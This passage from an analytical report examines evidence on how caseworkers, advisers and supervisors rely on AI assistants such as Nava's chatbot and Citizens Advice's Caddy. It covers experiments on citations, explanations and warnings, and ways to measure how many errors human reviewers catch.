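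The researchers attribute under-reliance to a lack of trust. Their survey only partly supports this, since three-quarters of the caseworkers with an assistant called its suggestions very or extremely helpful. Another possibility is that people tried to be selective without knowing how. They believed that about 76% of the suggestions were right and reported using about 70%. Someone who expects one suggestion in four to be wrong may feel she should reject about that many. If she can't tell which ones are wrong, most of the suggestions she rejects will be correct.

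Urging staff to trust the assistant would be risky. It would raise scores with an accurate assistant but remove what little resistance people had to wrong suggestions on questions they could answer themselves. Gosciak and colleagues instead propose telling staff how accurate the assistant is overall, showing confidence scores that match its real accuracy, or quoting the relevant policy word for word. For the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible, they suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot at all.

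They also planned to test whether citations make caseworkers more accurate, but they don't appear to have published any results yet. Work in other fields is mildly encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students were 5.6% more accurate with an assistant that quoted the case files than with no assistant. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made readers less inclined to believe incorrect statements about data.

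### Nava's assistant and its claim about hallucinations

The real assistant that inspired the experiment does provide quotations. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes it as a RAG tool that searches only the official documents used to train caseworkers. The model lists the paragraphs it used for its summary, and ordinary software copies them from the source and adds a link, so the model has no chance to invent a quotation. If the documents lack the answer, the model is instructed to reply that it does not know.

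Nava PBC found that one way of supplying the documents to the model produced more accurate answers but less helpful quotations, while another did the reverse. The team eventually combined the two methods to get both accurate answers and helpful quotations.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, state that the assistant "prevents hallucinations" through guardrails on what it may answer. Nava, explaining the design, says only that the instruction to admit ignorance "greatly reduces the likelihood" of hallucinated answers. Neither statement comes with a measured hallucination rate.

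Gosciak and colleagues tested the assistant on their 89 questions in multiple-choice form, and it answered 85% correctly. On the sets of 45 that caseworkers saw, its accuracy ranged from 76% to 82%. When the researchers had it reply in its own words, without answer options, as a caseworker would normally use it, it got 76% right.

These scores do not strictly disprove Nava's claim that the tool prevents hallucinations, since a wrong answer may come from a misapplied rule. Many of the failed free-text answers dwelt on minor details and never addressed the question. But a caseworker who hears that claim could easily conclude that she can rely on the tool's answers, when between one in seven and one in four failed on this test. One overall score is above the 81% break-even for easy questions, and the other is below it. Nava's assistant may well do better on easy questions than it does overall,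 but the study does not report its accuracy by difficulty.

### What the 14-week pilot could not establish

Nava also tried the assistant in daily work. It partnered with Amplifi, a nonprofit whose online tool, Benefit Navigator, lets caseworkers check what benefits and tax credits a client might get. The pilot lasted 14 weeks and involved 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen and colleagues compared caseworkers who had the assistant with those who did not, but did not assign them to the groups at random.

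About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the assistant, sending it an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use fell as the pilot went on. It was higher at organisations that took part actively in training and kept encouraging people to use the tool, and at those that deal with clients quickly instead of following them for months.

Respondents had mixed opinions of the assistant. Its Net Promoter Score, the share of enthusiastic users minus the share of unenthusiastic ones, was 11 on a scale from −100 to 100. Since 40% were enthusiastic, about 29% must have been unenthusiastic. The assistant's replies were fairly hard to read, at the level of the last three years of American high school, but the policy manuals are harder and require college-level reading.

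In interviews described in Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), users said they liked getting an answer in seconds while a client was in the office, and trusted the assistant more than Google because it showed its sources. Others did not use it because they forgot it existed, preferred official websites or felt they already knew the answer. Some wanted local information, such as nearby shelters, which the pilot version did not cover. Some feared passing on outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated.

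That last worry is sensible, and a "last updated" date would give staff something concrete to check. The other reasons point to a kind of under-reliance that the experiment could not detect. Every participant had a suggestion on the screen, so the only way to under-rely on it was to ignore it. In an office, a caseworker can also fail to ask, and an assistant she consults once a week can have little effect on her accuracy, good or bad.

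It is unclear whether the assistant made the work easier. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of Nava's full evaluation, says the assistant reduced the effort of learning the rules. Chen and colleagues themselves call the evidence promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey.

Their main finding, that the assistant improves accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, comes from the experiment, not the pilot. This is a relative figure, broadly in line with a gain of 21 percentage points on a base of 49%. Experts had chosen the experiment's suggestions in advance, and more than half of the assistants in it were right at least 96% of the time, while Nava's own scored 76% to 85%. Accuracy still rose by 24 points with assistants that were 80% to 93% accurate, so the benefit of a tool like Nava's could still be large.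 But participants did not have to phrase the questions themselves, and about a third of them had taken part in Nava's pilot. It is still unknown how accurate the caseworkers' advice was during those 14 weeks, with a live assistant and real clients.

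## Whether citations, explanations, warnings and tone make people check

The caseworkers in Los Angeles saw suggestions without sources or warnings, and their estimates of the assistant's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy. Most assistants add something to the answer, such as a link, a few sentences of reasoning or a note that AI can make mistakes. Experiments suggest that links help somewhat, that reasoning makes people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, and that general warnings do little.

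### Doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubt, checking and relying, which many experiments do not separate. Doubt, which they call skepticism, means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Checking means comparing the answer with another source, which may not expose an error. Relying means letting the answer affect a decision.

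Suppose three people at the hardware shop receive the assistant's wrong reply that the petrol mower is within the 60-day refund period. Priya thinks 60 days sounds generous for a petrol machine, but she has two other chats open and sends the reply. Tom doesn't doubt the reply but opens every link out of habit. He reads the first line of "Returns and refunds", sees "60 days" and sends the reply. Dana distrusts the assistant, so she ignores the reply without opening the link and tells the customer to ask the manufacturer for a free repair, which happens to be right.

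An experiment that recorded only what the customer heard would group Priya with Tom and count Dana as a success, even though Priya needs more time, Tom needs to see the exception, and Dana may later reject a correct answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

A person may doubt an answer because something in it looks odd, such as a contradiction, or because they know that answers on that subject are often wrong. An answer that misapplies a rule usually reads well and contains no contradiction, so staff would have to know that the assistant often gets refund exceptions wrong. None of the reviewed studies varied the subject of the questions to test whether such knowledge makes people more careful.

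### Sources and explanations

The most detailed evidence on links and explanations comes from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half the replies were wrong, but participants did not know how many. Replies included an explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither.

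| What came with the reply | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Many of the true answers are therefore surprising, which probably made the wrong replies more persuasive than usual. The correct answer in a customer service edge case can also be surprising, since 60 days sounds more like a normal refund period than 14.

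Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones, rating the justification an average of 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the reply was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also seemed to make a reply feel complete. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave no explanation or sources, but 28% of the time if it gave an explanation.

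A link makes checking easier because the reader does not have to find the right page. When Theta was wrong, adding sources raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points for replies without an explanation and by about 6 points for replies with one. Most RAG assistants resemble the version with both an explanation and sources, since they write out an answer and add links. In that version, 77% of participants still followed the wrong reply, and they felt more confident than with any other kind of wrong reply.

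It does not follow that an assistant should show links alone. Let a be the share of replies that are right. Based on the averages in the table, participants would score 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a) with sources alone and 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a) with both. Showing both gives the higher score if

a > 8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7),

or about 57%. An assistant worth using should be more accurate than that. At 90% accuracy, people would answer about 74 of 100 questions correctly with both and 69 with sources alone, although they would also follow about one more wrong reply. The calculation assumes that people would react to a mostly accurate system as they did to Theta, which the experiment did not test.

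Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Such contradictions helped some participants notice the error. Participants were correct 30% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 17% when it did not, but about 70% still accepted the contradicted answer. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

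Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar risk in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. New customer service staff are more like these students than like experienced doctors, because they too are still learning the rules they need to judge an explanation.

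### Opening the link and understanding the page

In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants opened at least one link on about 26% of the questions that offered links, and they did so about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who opens links. Even so, 63% of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

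People checked more in an earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They looked at sources in about 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. The presence of a researcher probably made them more careful, and service staff may also check more in a training session than during ordinary work. Follow-up prompts such as "explain step by step" helped little, and people kept the same answer after using them in 44 of 47 cases.

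The web pages in the experiment tended to contradict a wrong reply, but the first line of the shop's refund page appears to confirm one. Nava's tool copies the relevant paragraph onto the screen, which would not help if the search had missed the exception.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*VizCopilot*, 2025) described a prototype, developed largely at Microsoft, that shows people what the search left out as well as what it found. It maps a company's files by topic and highlights the ones the assistant used. Fourteen people who had used Microsoft's workplace assistant tested the prototype on about 10,000 invented emails, files, messages and calendar entries. The assistant repeatedly treated different employees with the same name as one person, and ten of the 14 noticed this when they looked at the files.

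A similar display might show a shop worker that the assistant had used the opening of "Returns and refunds" but not the "Exceptions" section. The study does not show how much this would help, because everyone used the plain chat version first and the researchers did not compare error rates. The display also may not get people to check when a question seems simple. Participants checked less in those cases, and they often misjudged which questions were simple. The mower question would seem simple to almost anyone who did not know about the exception.

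### General warnings and highlighted words

A general warning is easy to add, but it gives staff no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar wording in a randomised trial. According to Blanchard and colleagues, medical students working on diagnoses treated ChatGPT's advice much the same with or without the warning. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment on misinformation in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

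Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, obtained a somewhat better result with a longer warning. They recruited 400 online workers and asked each to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered first on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice and tested four versions of it:

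- One group saw the advice with no changes.
- Another saw a reminder to verify the information, because the model might not know the full context.
- A third saw words highlighted in pink or red where the model had been less certain of its wording.
- The last group saw an argument that implied the answer but did not state it, so they had to work it out.

The team highlighted words, or parts of words, according to the probability the model gave each one when generating it. They used red for those with a log probability below −1 (a probability below about 37%) and pink for those below −0.5 (about 61%).

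The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people resist wrong advice. With these changes, people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but that decline was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, though not on the jar task. None of the three changes significantly improved participants' final answers on either task.

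The reminder's success is fragile. It was one of 36 comparisons, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, while a service worker might see the same reminder forty times a day and soon stop reading it. Bo and colleagues expect such reminders to work best for new or occasional users.

The wording may also have mattered. The reminder gave a reason for doubt, that the model might not know the whole situation, and this is the problem when an assistant is missing the fact that a mower runs on petrol. "AI can make mistakes" gives no such reason. The experiment did not compare the two wordings, so this explanation is a guess.

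Highlighting is unlikely to expose a misapplied rule. If the retrieved passage contains "60 days", the model will probably give "60" a high probability, so the word will stay unmarked. Participants who saw highlighting rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without changes. Highlighting could therefore discourage staff from using good answers while leaving some of the worst ones unmarked.

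### Telling people where the system fails

A more specific warning could tell staff which kinds of question the assistant tends to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this idea in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. They used a simulated classifier, not a language model, so they could control its errors.

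Each participant judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer, and some also saw a warning on ten items of types the AI often got wrong. The warning might include the AI's accuracy on that type of item, such as 20%. The AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items, 40% of one difficult group and 20% of another.

Participants who saw the warnings were more accurate than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. The detailed results show a clear effect on error detection in only one of the six difficult groups, which contained two kinds of woodpecker, although Blanchard and colleagues describe the warnings as improving error detection across all three tasks. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answer did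 worse than those working alone, and the warnings removed that harm.

The woodpeckers differ visibly, so a person who knew that the AI confused them could look again and decide. A participant who learned that the AI was usually wrong about reviews with many exclamation marks might still be unable to tell whether a particular review was fake. There were only two possible answers and the AI was right about 20% of those reviews, so choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Yet the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on those reviews, perhaps because few people reasoned that way.

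A useful warning for the hardware shop would therefore include both the weakness and the remedy: "This assistant often misses exceptions for petrol machines. Look under 'Exceptions' before you promise a refund." To write it, the shop would need to know where its assistant fails, and finding out takes more than a few test questions per subject.

Cabrera and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people given warnings tended to rely more on the AI for the items without one, where it was usually right. This could lead to mistakes if an organisation's list of the AI's weak spots were incomplete, because staff might take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer was safe.

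### Copying, rereading and second thoughts

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 participants from two universities to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip within a time limit, with help from GPT-4. The researchers planted plausible errors in the model's replies and measured how many ended up in participants' work. Final answers reveal little about how people reach them, so a browser extension also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of three seconds or more.

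People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully before starting, move around the page in small steps and edit text after pasting it. Those who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the model's replies. Rereading was therefore not a sign of care when a person kept going back to the same wrong answer instead of the task or an outside source.

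Some participants hesitated over an error, questioned the model that had made it, and then accepted the error anyway. A shop worker who asks the assistant "Are you sure about the 60 days?" may also end up accepting a wrong answer, because a second search could return the same incomplete passages.

These are correlations, so preventing people from copying text would not necessarily make them more careful. People who are rushed or uninterested may both copy more and miss more errors. The patterns could still help a supervisor decide which conversations to review. A draft sent unchanged two seconds after it appeared would deserve more attention than one the sender read alongside its source. But an expert who knew the answer could also reply in two seconds, so speed alone does not prove carelessness.

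### An official voice at the Department for Education

An assistant's tone can affect how much people trust an answer and how easily they understand it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), which Blanchard and colleagues review, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues adjusted the wording of answers to match the model's actual confidence. Readers were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, so it would probably not help much when the assistant misapplies a rule.

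A trial at Britain's Department for Education (DfE) shows a more practical problem with tone. A central team there writes guidance on how to deliver policy and answers questions from regional officers. Each team member is an expert on one subject, while the officers are generalists. The trial aimed to help the experts answer these questions accurately and faster, according to *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, published in May 2026 by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the trial.

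Over three months, dxw and the department built two assistants that searched selected documents and intranet pages. In supervised sessions, officers first commented on the assistants' replies to old questions. After the team improved the software, officers used it on new questions for two weeks and kept a diary.

The instructions called for an authoritative voice and links to specific sections of the guidance. This suited the experts, who could follow the links and judge the detail, but worked less well for the generalists, who needed answers they could understand quickly. The team responded by using different voices for different parts of an answer. dxw says the official tone made the replies less useful to generalists, but does not claim that it made generalists trust wrong answers more.

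A citation can satisfy an expert and still be useless to the person who has to act on it. An expert who sees "section 4.2 applies, subject to section 7" knows to read section 7 next. A generalist may open section 4.2, recognise a few words from the question and conclude that the answer is right. Plain language would help her understand what the rule requires, but she could miss the warning if the model dropped "subject to section 7" to simplify the answer.

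The team found that the assistant worked best with extensive documents on a single subject and questions those documents answered. It could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but it could find the national guidance that an expert with local knowledge needed. Users also had to know enough to reword unclear questions and recognise inaccurate answers. This is a serious limitation when users are new to the job.

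dxw gives no error rates and does not report how many people took part, how often they opened the links or how much time they saved. The account comes from a company that helped build the assistants, although it is frank about where they failed. It is useful evidence about what practitioners noticed, but it cannot show whether the mixed voices made answers safer.

### From online volunteers to staff with a customer waiting

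Most of the people in these experiments were online workers or students, and none had a customer waiting. They are a reasonable stand-in for new staff, who also don't know enough to reject a wrong answer from memory. But service staff see similar questions every day, may learn which articles contain exceptions, and can ask a colleague. They also see the same links and warnings hundreds of times, so effects from a fifteen-minute experiment may fade.

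Training does not fully protect even professionals from wrong AI answers. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

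People's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to how well they use it. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, compared ordinary written guidance with a scripted chatbot. Participants had to choose the best savings account for a person who could put aside £200 a month. Those who had only the chatbot chose worse than those who had only the written guidance. Yet people in the groups with a chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. A service department that judged a new display by a staff survey could likewise favour one that staff use badly.

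Evidence on time pressure is thinner. Liu and colleagues set time limits short enough that participants would need the model's help to finish, but everyone worked under a limit, so the experiment did not test the effect of having more time. They cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues on AI-assisted decisions under time pressure, in which people who over-relied on the AI used the types of assistance differently from those who did not. Neither experiment studied service staff helping real customers, and Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of assistants provided by organisations are rare.

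Time probably matters a great deal, because checking is slow. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they ignored the sources. An extra minute per question would add 40 minutes a day for someone who answers 40 questions. If a reliable list of weak spots let them check only one question in five, checking would add eight minutes, but they would still need that time in their schedule.

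## Supervisor approval of every answer at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, has an AI assistant called Caddy that drafts answers to advisers' questions. In the original design, a supervisor, who knows the rules better than a new adviser, has to approve each draft before the adviser on the call sees it. This takes up supervisors' time, and it protects clients only if supervisors notice the errors.

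### From a trainee's question to an approved answer

The Citizens Advice offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, built Caddy with the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a British government team that makes AI tools for public services. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, the offices were responding to a shortage of experienced supervisors. A trainee with a difficult case used to message a supervisor and wait for guidance, and the waits grew as more people sought advice. Britain's advice charities are still short of experienced staff, and AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) describes advisers with experience leaving for better-paid work.

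Suppose the customer with the broken petrol mower rings Citizens Advice after the shop refuses her a refund. The trainee who takes the call types into the office chat software: "Client bought a mower six weeks ago, it won't start, shop won't refund. What are her rights?" Caddy, the AI assistant, searches a short list of trusted sources (in the pilot, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance). A language model then drafts an answer with links. In March 2025 that model was Anthropic's Claude, according to *Building Caddy*, SCVO's Q&A with Stuart Pearson, who leads innovation at the Greater Manchester offices.

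The supervisor sees the draft with a box for edits and two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down. If she approves it, the trainee receives the draft along with anything the supervisor added. If she rejects it, the trainee sees only her comments, as i.AI explains in its documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The trainee then explains the answer to the client in her own words.

For the mower, Caddy might draft, "The 30-day right to a full refund for faulty goods has passed." This is true under British consumer law, but it omits that the shop normally still has to repair or replace a faulty mower. A supervisor who checks only for false statements would approve the draft. To notice the omission and add a line about the repair, the supervisor has to think about what the client needs.

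### What the trial measured

i.AI and Citizens Advice began using Caddy at two centres in Greater Manchester, as UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reported, and later extended it to six local offices. The main results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the assistant. Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, published them in a blog post quoted in UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revision, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

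i.AI calls this a randomised controlled trial on its project page, *Caddy*, but does not appear to have published a full report. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) links to an evaluation report for another tool, Consult, but offers only "some details" for Caddy. It is therefore unclear how many advisers took part, how i.AI assigned them to groups and what help the control group had. Without the underlying rates, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

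Advisers also rated their own confidence and judged whether problems were resolved, and they presumably knew whether they had Caddy. Their confidence is weak evidence of good advice, since in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people became more confident in wrong replies that came with links or explanations. The project page presents the resolution figure as a fact about clients' problems, although Varotsis described it as what advisers said.

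Accounts of the time saved do not match:

- Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, and calls this a 50% drop, though it is 60%.
- Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a reprinted Sky News report, has the average phone call falling from eight minutes to four.
- The podcast VUX World's *Responsible AI, Real Results with Citizens Advice* credits Caddy with halving "average handle time".

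An average call of eight minutes is too short to include a ten-minute wait, so either few calls needed a supervisor or these figures measure different things. A faster answer doesn't shorten a call by the same amount, because the adviser still has to listen to the client and explain the rules.

The descriptions of the trial differ too. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices and mentions no control group. Sky News calls it a "months' long" trial. i.AI lists the six offices as a rollout, separately from the trial results, so they may not have hosted the randomised comparison. The evidence is too thin to establish how much Caddy improved the advice clients received, though none of this suggests that the results are false, and quicker answers are plausible when software does the searching and typing.

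### Why 80% approved is not 80% correct

Supervisors approved 80% of drafts, which Stanford Law School describes as correct answers "8 out of 10 times". Approval and correctness can differ, because a supervisor may miss an error or send back a correct draft that is vague or too long. The two rates would match if supervisors approved every correct draft and rejected every wrong one, or if they approved as many wrong drafts as they rejected correct ones.

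The number of wrong answers that get past a supervisor is

wrong answers released = N × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of drafts, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong drafts that supervisors catch. The approval rate depends on both unknowns and on a third, f, the share of correct drafts that supervisors send back:

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c).

One known figure cannot determine three unknown ones. In the invented examples below, each of four offices reviews 1,000 drafts and approves 800.

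| Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts sent back | Wrong answers released | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 190 | 40 | 5% |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 300 | 180 | 20 | 120 | 15% |

The office with 50 wrong drafts has the most accurate assistant, yet it gives advisers 40 wrong answers because its supervisors catch few errors. The office with 200 wrong drafts releases none of them. A manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell these offices apart. Caddy's real accuracy could be well above or well below 80%.

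The accounts of Caddy also differ in what they count as approval. i.AI counts drafts that needed no revision, while Stanford Law School counts drafts that supervisors approved, and a supervisor can approve a draft while adding missing information. If she approves the mower draft and adds the line about repair, Stanford's count might include it and i.AI's might not.

To measure accuracy, experts need enough time to compare answers with the truth. *Building better frontline services* describes how i.AI did this for Medguard, a research project on whether AI can find unsafe prescriptions. In the 277 cases that experts reviewed, the system detected every known prescribing problem, but it found all the relevant problems and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. A reviewer who checked only for the known problems would have missed these failures, which came mainly from bad reasoning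 about the patient's circumstances.

GOV.UK Chat, the government's public chatbot, is a closer comparison because it also answers from official guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that its team checked the answers to 1,338 questions in one study. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* puts the chatbot's accuracy in final testing at 90%. That figure can't be used as an estimate of Caddy's accuracy, because advisers are likely to ask harder questions than the public does. But it does measure the answers themselves, whereas an approval rate also depends on how carefully supervisors read them.

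### What a supervisor can and cannot notice

The four minutes cover the search, the draft and the review, so the supervisor has less than that to decide. She has time to read a short answer and open a link, but not to look for an exception that the search missed. She may also have drafts from other trainees waiting, each with a client on the phone. If she takes longer, the trainee notices the delay, but nobody sees the error she might have prevented.

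Like Caddy, the supervisor didn't hear the client. She knows the rules but relies on the trainee for the facts, and the trainee may not recognise which ones matter. If the trainee leaves out that the mower was second-hand, or that the client bought it from a neighbour instead of a shop, both Caddy and the supervisor will answer a different question from the client's. Vague questions were one of the main weaknesses in the pilot, and the team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

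Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested a form of review that avoids this problem. Its tool, described in *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, drafts the letter a client receives after talking to an adviser. Advisers found more than 45% of the letters ready to send, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who took part in the conversation can notice when a letter misstates the client's debts, but she is less likely to notice when it repeats her own mistake about the rules. A separate supervisor might catch that mistake.

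Caddy's supervisors also read a fluent answer before they have worked out their own. In Los Angeles, plausible wrong suggestions led many caseworkers to give wrong answers to questions they could probably have answered correctly alone. Supervisors know more than those caseworkers did, and their job is to find faults, so they may be misled less often, but no published figures show whether they are. To guard against this, a supervisor could write down her own answer before reading the draft, but that would use up much of the time Caddy saves.

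A more accurate assistant may make review harder, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rayed bags. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

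Reading advice is a different task from searching pictures. There was little sign of the same effect in the Los Angeles experiment, but caseworkers there saw far fewer suggestions than a supervisor sees in a month. Even if the effect carried over in full, supervisors would still release fewer wrong answers with a better assistant. Out of 1,000 drafts with 500 errors, supervisors who missed 7% would release 35 wrong answers. With ten errors and a miss rate of 30%, they would release three. However, they would spend far more time for each error they caught. At one minute per review, they would catch seven of the ten errors in 1,000 reviews, or one for every two hours and 23 minutes of reviewing.

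### Ways to check the reviewers

An office can estimate what share of errors its supervisors catch by planting known errors in their queue. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapons were fake. Suppose an office plants 50 wrong drafts and its supervisors catch 35, or 70%. If they also reject 84 real drafts as wrong in the same period, there were probably about 120 wrong drafts among the real ones (84 / 0.7), and about 36 of them reached advisers.

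The estimate in this invented example is uncertain because only 50 errors were planted. The true catch rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%, which would put the number of released errors between about 18 and 68. Drafts that supervisors have already rejected make realistic tests, but their errors may be easier to catch than the ones supervisors usually miss.

Planting errors has its own risks. If a supervisor approves a planted draft, the software has to stop it from reaching a trainee, and the fake questions take time away from real ones. Supervisors should know in advance that the office runs these tests and what it does with the results. If they fear punishment, they may start rejecting anything doubtful, and trainees will wait longer for correct answers.

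To measure how often wrong answers reached advisers, an expert can review a random sample of approved answers a second time, checking them against the sources without a client waiting. If she finds ten errors in 200 answers, the error rate among approved answers is about 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 9%. At ten minutes per answer, the review takes 33 hours of an expert's time, and the charity is short of experts. It also comes too late to prevent harm unless someone calls the affected clients back. Managers can't assume this will happen, since auditors found no sign that the Canada Revenue Agency had corrected the wrong information its own evaluators noticed.

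Recording why supervisors reject drafts would take less effort. Caddy already has a comment box, but reasons chosen from a fixed list would be easier to count: unsupported claim, misapplied rule, outdated rule, omission, unclear question, poor wording. These records would separate wrong drafts from poorly worded ones and show which knowledge base articles cause problems. The Money Advice Trust (2026) collected similar detail in two pilots, each with 20 advisers, covering 191 and 370 letters. Advisers answered four questions, reported problems and rated each letter red, amber or green. Choosing a reason would take a few seconds per draft, and a hurried supervisor may pick whichever comes first. The records would also omit errors that supervisors missed.

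Supervisors could instead review only the answers that could do most harm, such as those about evictions, immigration or appeal deadlines. If an office reviews 300 of every 1,000 drafts and 2% of the other 700 are wrong, advisers would receive 14 wrong answers among those 700. Reviewing them too would stop about ten of the errors if supervisors catch 70%, but would take nearly 12 hours at a minute per answer. That time could do more good if supervisors spent it on the 300 risky questions.

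Risk-based review depends on sorting questions correctly, and edge cases often look routine. The question about the mower, for example, would probably count as low-risk. A sensible sorting rule would therefore be based on more than the subject. It might also send a draft to a supervisor if the question leaves out a date or an amount, if the sources contradict each other, or if the rules changed recently. Software can do some of this sorting, but it also makes errors.

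### Whether every answer needs approval

The main argument for loosening review is that having supervisors approve every answer recreates the bottleneck Caddy was meant to relieve. Advisers in the pilot asked for permission to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to explore this for experienced staff. Delay can also harm clients, who may hang up or miss a deadline while a correct draft waits for approval.

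Reviewing every answer would be even harder in a large government department. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, suggested that Caddy's savings could extend to HMRC, the British tax authority, which he said has 100,000 conversations a day. If one in ten produced a question for the assistant and each review took two minutes, HMRC would need about 48 supervisors, each reviewing answers for seven hours a day.

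A weakness of self-approval is that experienced advisers will tend to consult Caddy about subjects they don't know well, so they can't easily judge the answers they approve. An assistant saves no time on simple questions that staff can already answer from memory, as dxw points out from its trial at the Department for Education.

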